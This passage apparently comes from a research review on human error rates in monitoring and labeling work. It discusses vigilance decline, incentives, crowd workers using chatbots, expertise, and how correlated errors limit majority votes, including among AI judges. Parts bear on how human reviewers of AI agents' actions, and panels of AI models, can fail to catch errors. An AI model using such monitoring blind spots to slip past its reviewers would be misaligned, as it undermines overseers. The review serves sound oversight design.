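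Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task closer to real monitoring work in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They asked 180 people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, four new numbers appeared, and participants pressed a key if the numbers seemed too high overall to be normal. One set in five represented an attack. The detection rate fell by only 1 percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.6.

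The researchers' model suggests that people's attention lapsed more often by the end, on an estimated 7% of items compared with 5% at the start, but that they also got better at judging the numbers, which nearly offset the lapses. The session lasted only twelve minutes, and in a longer one lapses might outweigh the benefit of practice. Gyles and colleagues describe earlier results on symbolic tasks as very inconsistent, with some experiments finding a decline, others no change, and at least one an improvement.

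Approving an AI agent's actions resembles another laboratory task, in which people press a key for nearly every item and must hold back on rare exceptions. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants doing a demanding version held back on 59% of the exceptions in the first quarter of the session and 50% in the last. With an easier version, the rate stayed at about 65% throughout. The comparison is loose because a laboratory participant has to stop a fast reflex, while a person approving a command can take as long as they like.

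#### What causes the decline, and what prevents it

Researchers still disagree about whether tired observers lose the ability to recognize a target, become more reluctant to report one, or stop paying attention for a while. Reluctance lowers false alarms as well as detections, while a loss of ability lowers only detections.

The difference is hard to measure because false alarms are often rare from the start. Suppose an observer begins with 80% detections and 1% false alarms, then grows more cautious. Detections might fall to 65%, but false alarms can fall by at most one percentage point, so the observer seems to have lost ability. Thomson and colleagues used this argument to challenge much of the recent evidence. Klein and Feltmate agree that some reported losses are artifacts of this kind but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all. Under all three explanations, the reviewer misses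 more errors.

Breaks and feedback help more reliably than telling people to pay attention. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or information about performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another early experiment in which a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

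Feedback reduced the decline in two experiments by Robison and colleagues but made no difference in a third. They told some students their accuracy after each block of about two minutes. In the nine-minute experiment, the detection rate fell by about 2 points with feedback and 13 without it. In the 18-minute experiment, it fell by about 7 points with feedback and 23 without it. The third experiment was at a different university, where students performed better overall and so may have needed feedback less.

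High stakes may also help. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, the decline disappeared when people expected to lose a large sum for poor performance, but that experiment had only 18 participants.

### Long labeling projects

Unlike people watching a screen, labelers usually set their own pace and can stop when they are tired. Under these conditions, error rates can remain stable for a long time. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues analyzed millions of annotations by paid crowd workers. In one task, a typical small judgment, workers saw a picture with a question and answer, and decided whether the question was relevant and the answer correct. The 177 workers who completed at least 100 batches of 50 such checks agreed with the majority of three workers 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. Accuracy in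 two writing tasks fell by only about one percentage point.

These results probably overstate how well the average worker does. People who became bored or careless could leave, and the analysis includes only those who did about five hours of work or more. It also compares the beginning and end of each person's time on the project, often weeks apart, so it could miss a decline within each sitting.

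By contrast, agreement fell sharply in a much smaller project, described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. With the version of kappa the paper used, this means that pairs of students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh.

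Some of the evidence suggests fatigue. Two students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people might if they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Haste doesn't seem to explain the drop in agreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds, but most of that change came well before agreement dropped, and tweets labeled quickly were no more likely to cause disagreement.

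Agreement was far more closely related to how far apart in time the three students labeled a tweet. When all three labeled it within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Labels in the later batches were more spread out, perhaps because of exams and deadlines. Abdulmumin and colleagues treat this spread as a cause of lower quality, but students working at the same moment may have been sitting together and discussing the tweets, even though the procedure called for independent labels. In that case the early agreement was too high, and the later figures are closer to what three independent people would produce. The data include no reference answers from outside the group, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell at all.

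Comparable measurements for content moderators, or for people who approve the actions of AI agents, are hard to find. Their work resembles the tasks behind both kinds of evidence, since they may have to keep up with a queue for a whole shift while real problems remain rare. The stable results from crowd workers are therefore weak evidence that a moderator is as accurate in the eighth hour as in the first.

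### Stress, including too little of it

Engineers who estimate human error often handle such conditions with multipliers. They start from the error rate for a task under good conditions and multiply it according to the stress the person is under. Panko reproduces a set of these from Swain and Guttmann's handbook for nuclear plants:

| Stress | Kind of task | Skilled worker | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
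| Very low | Step-by-step | ×2 | ×2 |
| Very low | Dynamic | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum | Step-by-step | ×1 | ×1 |
| Optimum | Dynamic | ×1 | ×2 |
| Moderately high | Step-by-step | ×2 | ×4 |
| Moderately high | Dynamic | ×5 | ×10 |

A step-by-step task follows a written procedure, while a dynamic task requires diagnosis, decisions or keeping track of several things at once. A novice is someone who has done the work for less than six months. If a skilled worker makes mistakes in 1% of dynamic tasks under good conditions, the handbook predicts 5% under moderately high stress.

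The doubling of the error rate under very low stress is the most relevant entry for oversight. The handbook gives the same increase for a skilled worker doing step-by-step work under moderately high stress. A person watching an AI system that almost never does anything wrong has very little to do, and making a reviewer's job as undemanding as possible could therefore raise the error rate.

The multipliers are too rough for a precise forecast. The handbook relies partly on expert opinion, and such round numbers look more like experts' judgments than measurements. They also come from nuclear plants, where "moderately high stress" might mean responding to an alarm, and nobody can say exactly what the equivalent is for someone labeling text against a deadline. The direction of the effects is more credible than their size, because separate experiments show that people make more mistakes when they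 have to hurry and when they have watched for too long with little happening.

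## Do pay, training and expertise lower the error rate?

Pay lowers the error rate when people can do better by trying harder and expect someone to notice their mistakes. Even then, the measured gains are modest. In one experiment, a bonus of twice the base pay helped proofreaders find about one more of every 20 typos. Training and feedback bring gains of a few percent, and screening mainly removes people who aren't trying. Expertise does little to prevent slips but greatly reduces errors on questions that require specialized knowledge.

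### Pay

In 2009, Mason and Watts tested whether higher pay buys more work, better work or both. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small jobs, sorted sets of traffic-camera images into chronological order. They earned nothing, 1 cent, 5 cents or 10 cents per set and could stop whenever they liked. Higher-paid workers sorted more sets but were no more accurate. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes this result as unsurprising, because a worker on a fixed rate gains more by starting the next task than by perfecting the current one.

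A bonus for accuracy can lower the error rate. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, planted 20 typos in an article of 500 to 700 words and paid MTurk workers $0.50 to find them. Some workers could earn another $1 if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those without it, so their miss rate was 6.5 percentage points lower. The bonus cost an average of 47 cents per worker, or about 36 cents for each extra typo found.

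Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more typos, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that the workers weren't sure how good their work had to be. Customers on MTurk can reject work and refuse to pay for it, so workers with more money at stake have more reason to be careful. To test this, the researchers guaranteed some workers their base pay if they found at least one typo. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos, a drop about as large as the gain from the bonus.

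Ho and colleagues express the worker's choice as a sum:

expected benefit = base pay × chance of receiving it + bonus × chance of earning it − cost of the effort

Both chances are the worker's own estimates, and both depend on the quality of the work. Suppose a worker believes a second reading would raise the chance of earning the bonus from 40% to 70%. With a $1 bonus, the second reading is worth 30 cents, or three minutes' work at $6 an hour. With a 5-cent bonus, it is worth 1.5 cents, or nine seconds' work. In the experiment, a 5-cent bonus made little or no difference. Even a large bonus would fail if the worker thought nobody would check or a second reading wouldn't help.

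Whether effort helps depends on the task, as the results for four tasks show:

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted typos | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of images are identical | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute | Significantly more correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No significant effect |
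| Transcribing speech with a heavy accent | No | No significant effect |

Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the spoken words right, but a bonus doesn't help someone make out an unclear word. Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at fixed pay before offering bonuses. If the people who take longer do no better, a bonus is unlikely to help.

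#### Later tests

Research since 2020 supports these limits. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, MTurk workers drew boxes around all the faces in a photograph. The score, from 0 to 100, was the average overlap between their boxes and the correct ones. Workers on a standard rate scored 73.7. Another group, who received 4 cents per photograph and a promise of 4 cents for each further face they labeled correctly, scored 59.5. Ho and colleagues had added a bonus to normal pay, whereas this scheme replaced most of the normal pay with the promised bonus. The researchers suspect that workers didn't want to do so much work without guaranteed pay for it.

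Even very large bonuses may not reduce errors on hard reasoning problems. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, with a bonus of up to $1.30 for some and $130 for others. The larger bonus was more than these students' typical monthly income. They took about 40% longer when they could earn it, but their accuracy didn't measurably improve on five of the six kinds of problem. Error rates with the larger bonus still ranged from 40% to 90%. The experiment can't rule out small benefits, and on the least precisely measured kind of problem, the improvement could have been as large as 18 percentage points.

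In one of the problems, people estimate the chance that a woman with a positive breast scan has breast cancer. The disease affects 1% of women her age, and the scan detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of women without cancer. The answer is only about 8%, because false alarms among the many healthy women far outnumber the cancers found. People usually give a much higher figure, and those who don't know how to combine the numbers gain little from thinking for longer. The exception in the experiment was a set of questions like the bat-and-ball puzzle, where a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. Higher stakes improved scores on these by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because more people stopped to check.

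A bonus can also reward the wrong thing. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing payments for experiments on how people make decisions with AI, warns that the measure behind a bonus should reflect the real goal. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, could reward a question with a wrong answer key as well as a hard one. When no reference answers exist, a project can pay people for matching their peers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) found that workers were more accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. But if most people make the same mistake on an item, this scheme pays them for that mistake.

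Cutting a bonus partway through a project can do more harm than setting it low from the start. Yin and colleagues had workers look for five differences between two pictures, then do the same with another pair. When the bonus stayed the same for both tasks, workers did equally well with 4 cents and 32 cents. But when it fell from 32 cents to 4, their scores dropped on the second task. Their change in score between tasks was worse by 0.62 differences out of five than that of workers who were offered 4 cents both times.

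### Feedback, training and screening

Control questions can teach workers as well as test them. In the face-labeling experiment, some workers saw the correct boxes next to their own after each control question. They scored 75.5, compared with 73.7 for workers without feedback, and worked slightly faster. Feedback was the only method tried that raised quality; two changes to the pay and three ways of dividing the work did not. An improved version, which combined feedback with warnings and bonuses and adjusted how often the control questions appeared, scored 7.5 points above the group without feedback.

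The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Gadiraju and colleagues, in which training improved performance by 5% and cut the time taken by 40% across four tasks, including spotting spam and transcribing images. But workers can pick up a bias from the training examples. If nine of ten are harmless, people may learn to answer "harmless" when in doubt.

Excluding weak workers can reduce errors much more than training does, if some of the workers are very weak. Suppose four in five workers have an error rate of 5% and the rest answer yes-or-no questions at random, so that 14% of all answers are wrong. If workers were tested on ten control questions and allowed two mistakes, 99% of the careful workers and 5% of the random ones would pass, and the error rate would fall to 5.6%. But if the weaker workers had an error rate of 10% instead, most of them would pass too, and the same test would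 lower the error rate only from 6% to 5.95%.

Where a project recruits also affects the quality of the data it gets. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,200 participants from ten recruitment platforms. Platforms with their own panels supplied better data than marketplaces that pool people from many suppliers. The panels looked more expensive but cost less per usable response. Gordon has an interest in this result because he works for Prolific, a recruitment platform, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports. But *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) also found that platforms differ in how many participants give meaningful answers.

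A worker's approval rating is a much weaker filter. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected 83.7% of MTurk participants and 8% of Prolific participants of using a chatbot to answer a short survey, even though every participant had an approval rating above 98%.

### When workers ask a chatbot

Estimates of how often crowd workers use chatbots vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used them when summarizing medical abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the share at around 30% for a similar task on Prolific. In both studies, the researchers deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

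The newest figures, from ordinary work on Prolific, are far lower. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them with 712,930 submissions by the same people. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this share didn't grow between December 2022 and February 2026. The true share could be higher, because about three quarters of the participants also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't observe. But the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT, and including them might lower the share.

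Prolific's detector of AI-written text checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, as most small judgment tasks do. The risk of losing pay was also tiny. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had forbidden AI and the payment decision was available. If Ho and colleagues are right that fear of rejection keeps people careful, approval rates this high also weaken honest workers' incentive to be careful.

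When some answers come from a chatbot, a measured "human" error rate is really a mixture:

measured error rate = (1 − s) × error rate of unaided people + s × error rate of assisted answers

Here *s* is the share of assisted answers. Suppose unaided people get 10% of answers wrong and assisted answers are wrong 2% of the time. The measured error rate is then 9.9% if 1% of the answers are assisted, 7.6% if 30% are, and 3.6% if 80% are. At Prolific's average level, assistance barely changes the error rate. At the level that Xu and Malkin suspected on MTurk, we could learn very little from the measured rate about how often people err on their own.

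The bias can also go the other way. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though leading chatbots answered it correctly. Perhaps these workers used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading carefully.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem for oversight. Veselovsky and colleagues found that AI-written summaries kept more of the important terms than human ones but were much more alike. Lin (2026) warns in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that such data can look human while containing systematic distortions from the model. Two labelers who ask the same chatbot may agree on the same wrong answer. If a developer then uses their labels to check that chatbot's work, the mistake will count as a correct answer.

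The risk varies greatly between projects because a few people do most of the copying. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A project with ten labelers may therefore have almost no AI-assisted answers, or many if one of the ten uses AI heavily.

Bans and technical barriers reduce chatbot use but don't end it. On Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues asked some workers not to use AI and showed them the text as an image so they couldn't copy it. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" when asked for an explanation.

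Some accounts may have no person behind them. Gordon and colleagues detected automated agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another 2026 study, reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. People tested in person failed 2.4% of the time. If the tests catch every agent, correcting for that false-alarm rate puts the share of agents at about 4% to 40%. But inattentive people answering online may fail more often than people in a supervised room, which would make these estimates too high.

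### Expertise

Experience reduces ordinary errors less than most people expect. Panko cites studies from 1975 to 1993 in which inexperienced people commonly made about twice as many errors as experienced ones. The stress multipliers in the nuclear handbook also imply that inexperienced people make at most twice as many errors. Panko reports that error rates don't fall much after about six months of experience.

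Experience may help even less with checking. Panko describes a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people with more spreadsheet experience finished their inspections sooner but found no more errors than the others. They might have found more if they had used the time they saved to check again.

Expertise had a very different effect in *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% of the questions right. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

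The way the researchers collected the questions widened this gap. Specialists wrote them and earned bonuses when other specialists answered correctly and outsiders didn't. The best-known subset, GPQA Diamond, goes further by keeping mainly questions that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong. The scores therefore show how large the gap can be when a lack of knowledge limits accuracy, but they don't measure the gap on typical science questions.

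Using an expert instead of an outsider on GPQA prevents 31 errors per 100 questions, since the experts got 35% wrong and the outsiders 66%. The outsiders' error rate is only about 1.9 times the experts', close to Panko's ratio for novices, but a similar ratio means far fewer errors prevented when both rates are low. If a novice mistypes 4% of entries and an experienced clerk mistypes 2%, hiring the clerk prevents 2 errors per 100. Correcting for guessing widens the gap on GPQA. If people either know the answer or pick one of the four options at random, the experts knew 53% of the answers and the outsiders 12%.

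The difference arises because some errors are slips and others come from ignorance. People make slips on tasks they already know how to do, so more knowledge does little to prevent them. Someone who lacks the knowledge will keep getting the question wrong however carefully they work, unless they can learn what they need in the time available. Most of the non-experts in GPQA couldn't do that, even with web access.

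Many real tasks involve both slips and gaps in knowledge. A dog breeder, for example, would probably have avoided many of the careful ImageNet annotator's mistakes about breeds. But experts still slip in their own field. GPQA's experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting the clear mistakes they identified once they had seen the correct answers and explanations. About a quarter of their errors were therefore ones they had the knowledge to avoid.

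## How far do repeated judgments cancel errors?

If each judge gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong on 0.7% of questions and a majority vote of five on 0.12%. But if everyone gets the same 1% of questions wrong, adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 1%. In experiments on copying data, screening studies and inspecting code, adding a second person or a small team has typically removed between half and nine tenths of the errors that one person would leave.

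### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Three judges reach a wrong verdict if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are. Suppose each has an error rate of *e*. There are three possible pairs of wrong judges, and each pair is wrong while the third judge is right with probability e²(1 − e). All three are wrong with probability e³. Therefore

P(majority of three is wrong) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

With *e* at 0.05, this is 0.007125 + 0.000125, or about 0.7%. For five judges, the same reasoning adds up the chances that three, four or five of them are wrong:

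P(majority of five is wrong) = 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

| Error rate of one judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |

Voting helps most when people are already accurate. Five judges cut a 5% error rate by a factor of more than 40, but a 30% error rate by only about half.

A project can also get the same verdicts as a three-judge vote with fewer judgments by asking two judges and calling in a third only if they disagree. At a 5% error rate, two judges disagree on 9.5% of questions, so the project needs an average of about 2.1 judgments per question.

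These results hold only if judges make their mistakes independently and each judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, not just on average. Suppose that 5% of questions have a tempting wrong answer that 60% of people choose, and that people get 2.1% of the other questions wrong. Each judge's overall error rate is then 5%. A vote of five removes almost all of the ordinary mistakes, but it raises the error rate on the tempting questions from 60% to 68%, so the overall rate falls only to 3.4%. A huge panel would get every tempting question wrong and every other question right, so its error rate would be 5% again.

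### Shared errors set a floor

Now suppose that all judges are wrong on the same 1% of questions, perhaps because the instructions are misleading. Each judge still has an overall error rate of 5%, so they get about 4.04% of the remaining questions wrong, independently of one another. A vote of five is wrong on 0.062% of those remaining questions. The total is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00062 = 0.0106

or about 1.06%, nine times the rate for independent judges. Going from five judges to five hundred would remove only the last 0.06 percentage points.

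Unanimity doesn't reveal the shared errors either. The five judges in this example would all agree on about 82% of questions, and 1.2% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. If all their errors were independent, fewer than one unanimous answer in a million would be wrong.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. As a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

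effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here *n* is the number of members and γ is the correlation between two members' votes, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for identical ones. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/γ independent votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The formula describes how much the share of votes varies by chance, so it doesn't directly predict the error rate.

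A panel of AI models can be worth far fewer independent votes than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

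Modest correlations matter most when a scheme relies on at least one member of the group being right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong in about five cases out of 100 million. At a correlation of 0.2, this happened in about five cases out of 10,000.

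### Entering data twice

Clinical researchers often have two people type the same forms and then compare the results, a method called double entry. Panko recommended it for spreadsheets, reasoning that typing errors are probably random, so two people are unlikely to make the same one.

In *A comparison of error detection rates* (2003), Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues measured how often double data entry misses errors. They used 560 forms from a Japanese registry of kidney transplants, on which the first typist got 0.34% of the fields wrong. When a different typist entered the forms again, comparing the two entries exposed 88.3% of these errors. In most of the remaining 11.7% of cases, both typists presumably entered the same wrong value, because the comparison can expose an error only if the entries differ. If their errors were independent, the second typist would have made an error of any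 kind in only about 0.34% of the fields the first typist got wrong. Repeated errors were therefore at least 34 times as common as chance would produce, perhaps because some entries on the forms were hard to read.

When the same typist entered the forms again, the comparison exposed only 69.0% of the errors. About another 19% came to light only when a different typist re-entered the forms, and about 12% survived both checks. These three groups roughly match the occasion, person and item effects in Chew and colleagues' model of labeling errors. The split may differ elsewhere because the study had only two typists.

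Typing the data again (double entry) also worked much better than checking it. When one person read the entries aloud and another compared them with the form, they found 59.5% of the errors if the reader hadn't typed the data and 39.9% if the reader had. Reading aloud took 57.9 hours in total, compared with 74.8 for double entry. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to different data-entry methods. Students who checked their entries by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check at all.

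Results differ across other studies on how much double entry helps. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, found 8 errors in 21,608 check-box fields after single entry and 1 after double entry. In Garza and colleagues' pooled data, double entry only halved the error rate, to 0.14%. But most of the studies behind the pooled figures used just one method. Teams that chose double entry may have had harder forms or counted errors more strictly, so the pooled comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

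### Two screeners and teams of inspectors

Two people can't form a majority when they disagree, so many projects act if either person raises a flag. If two independent checkers each have a miss rate of *m* and a false-alarm rate of *f*, then

miss rate of the pair = m²
false-alarm rate of the pair = 1 − (1 − f)²

A second checker greatly reduces misses but almost doubles the false alarm rate when false alarms are rare.

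*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020) reports a randomized trial in which 280 people made 24,942 decisions about whether to keep abstracts for a review. Single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant studies. Pairs missed 2.5%, compared with the 1.8% expected if their errors were independent. Adding the second screener also raised the share of irrelevant abstracts wrongly kept from 20.8% to 31.3%, which means reading about 105 more papers in full for every 1,000 irrelevant abstracts.

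The value of a second screener depends on how good the first one is. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier review that found a single screener missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%.

In software inspection, Panko puts the detection rate at 70% to 80% for groups and between 20% and 60% for one person. If each person finds 50% of the errors, the middle of his higher range for individuals, three people working independently would together find 87.5%. Groups find fewer than that, which would suggest that inspectors tend to overlook the same errors. If each person finds 30%, the middle of his lower range, three would find 66%, and groups would do better than independence predicts. The prediction also depends on the size of the group, which Panko's range doesn't specify, so we can't tell from these figures how independent inspectors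 are.

Groups can also prevent errors while the work is under way. In one spreadsheet experiment that Panko lists, students working alone made errors in 5.6% of cells, pairs in 3.8% and groups of four in 1.9%. In another, the error rate was 4.6% for individuals and 1.0% for groups of three, close to the 0.6% that a vote of three independent people would give. But these experiments included only 11 groups of four and 15 groups of three. In a third experiment, pairs had an error rate of 8%, no clear improvement on the 7% to 10% for individuals.

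### When a second checker relaxes

People may also try less hard because somebody else is doing the same job, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people watched an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. When they worked in pairs and expected only the team's result to count, each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so the pair together did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, the loafing disappeared and pairs did better than people working alone.

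Loafing is less of a problem when people work one after the other and the second person can't see what the first one found. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated breast scans for a rare target, the letter E. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. Those in teams searched as long and as thoroughly as those working alone. A solo inspector found 40% of the targets, and two inspectors together found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent solo inspectors. False alarms also rose, from 1.6 per 320 images with one inspector to 3.0 with two.

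In another experiment, second inspectors could see marks that supposedly came from the first inspectors but actually followed a script. For most of the session, the marks were all correct. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 seconds for people working alone. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone wasn't significant. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors may therefore have come from first inspectors trying harder because a colleague would see their work, rather than from second inspectors loafing. In the last quarter of the session, the script left every target unmarked. Second inspectors found 34% of these targets, about the same as the 36% for people working alone.

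Cymek also describes stronger effects in earlier research. In a simulated chemical plant where people had several tasks at once, those who could see a reliable colleague's results checked much less. In a document-checking experiment, the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. Improving the first checker may therefore help less if the second can see the first one's results.

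Hiding earlier answers can also improve accuracy when the task is to label images. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared a majority vote of independent annotators with one annotator whose work two others checked in turn. With independent annotators, false alarms were 3% lower when people located objects in aerial or satellite images and 12% lower when they traced the objects' outlines, but misses were no less common.

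### How often do two people make the same mistake?

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) describes a measure called *error consistency*, which applies kappa to whether two observers are right or wrong on each item, rather than to the answers they give. For two people with the same error rate *e*, it simplifies to

error consistency = (share of items both get wrong − e²) / (e − e²)

Direct measurements for small judgment tasks are hard to find, but the results above allow rough estimates:

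| Mistake | One person wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong in practice | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyping a value (Kawado and colleagues) | 0.34% | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.11 |
| Rejecting a relevant study (2020 screening trial) | 13.4% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.06 |
| Keeping an irrelevant study (2020 screening trial) | 20.8% | 4.3% | 10.3% | 0.36 |
| Missing a letter in a simulated scan (Cymek) | 50% and 54% | 27% | 29% | 0.07 |

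The screening estimates assume that the pair kept a study if either person accepted it, which would explain why misses fell while false alarms rose. The figure for rejected studies is especially uncertain. Given the trial's margin of error, it could be anywhere from zero, meaning no overlap, to about 0.27.

People missed letters almost independently, as expected if the misses depended on where each person looked. But they wrongly kept many of the same irrelevant studies, probably the ones with uninformative abstracts. If 0.36 is typical of questions about unclear material, even an enormous panel is worth fewer than three independent votes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) reports similar levels of agreement beyond chance, up to 0.40, among crowd workers who judged images related to the workings of a neural network, but that figure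 covers all their answers, not only the wrong ones.

Even low error consistency can matter when errors are rare. For typing it is only 0.11, but it accounts for almost all of the errors that remain after double entry.

### How many crowd workers match an expert?

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, asked how many cheap labels are as good as one from an expert. Ten workers on MTurk rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and joy, and for how positive it was overall. On average, the mean of four workers' ratings followed the ratings of a group of experts as closely as a single expert's did.

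The number of workers needed to match an expert varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers didn't quite match an expert. The comparison treats the experts' shared view as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that the experts have in common.

Snow and colleagues also tested votes on questions with fixed answers. The combined vote of ten workers matched the reference answer on 94% of questions about which of two events came first, and on 89.7% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of the sentence questions, depending on the part of the collection. In a third task, workers decided which kind of president a text referred to, and their vote differed from the reference on one of 177 items. Nine of the ten workers had rejected that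 reference answer, which wrongly classified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

The mismatches that remain on 10% of the sentence questions may not all be shared errors. A majority vote of ten independent workers would still get about 10% of questions wrong if each worker had an error rate of 30%. Some workers in the study were far less accurate than others, so counting every vote equally wastes information about who is reliable.

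### Weighting votes by each worker's errors

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate workers' reliability without any reference answers. The method alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each worker's pattern of errors:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as a provisional label.
2. Compare each worker's answers with the provisional labels, and calculate how often the worker gives each answer for each kind of item.
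3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label on every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each judge whether 100 commands are dangerous. The majority calls 20 of them dangerous and 80 safe. Comparing each person's answers with the majority gives these counts:

| Worker | Flagged, of the 20 "dangerous" commands | Flagged, of the 80 "safe" commands |
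|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 1 |
| Ben | 14 | 16 |
| Cal | 12 | 20 |

Ann flagged one of the commands but Ben and Cal did not, so the majority called it safe. Recalculating its label starts with the odds that any command is dangerous, which are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each person's answer then multiplies those odds by how many times as likely that answer is for a dangerous command as for a safe one. Ann flags 80% of dangerous commands and 1.25% of safe ones, so her flag multiplies the odds by 64. Ben leaves 30% of dangerous commands and 80% of safe ones unflagged, so his answer multiplies them by 0.375. Cal leaves 40% of dangerous commands and 75% of safe ones unflagged, so Cal's answer multiplies them by 0.533.

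odds that the command is dangerous = 0.25 × 64 × 0.375 × 0.533 = 3.2

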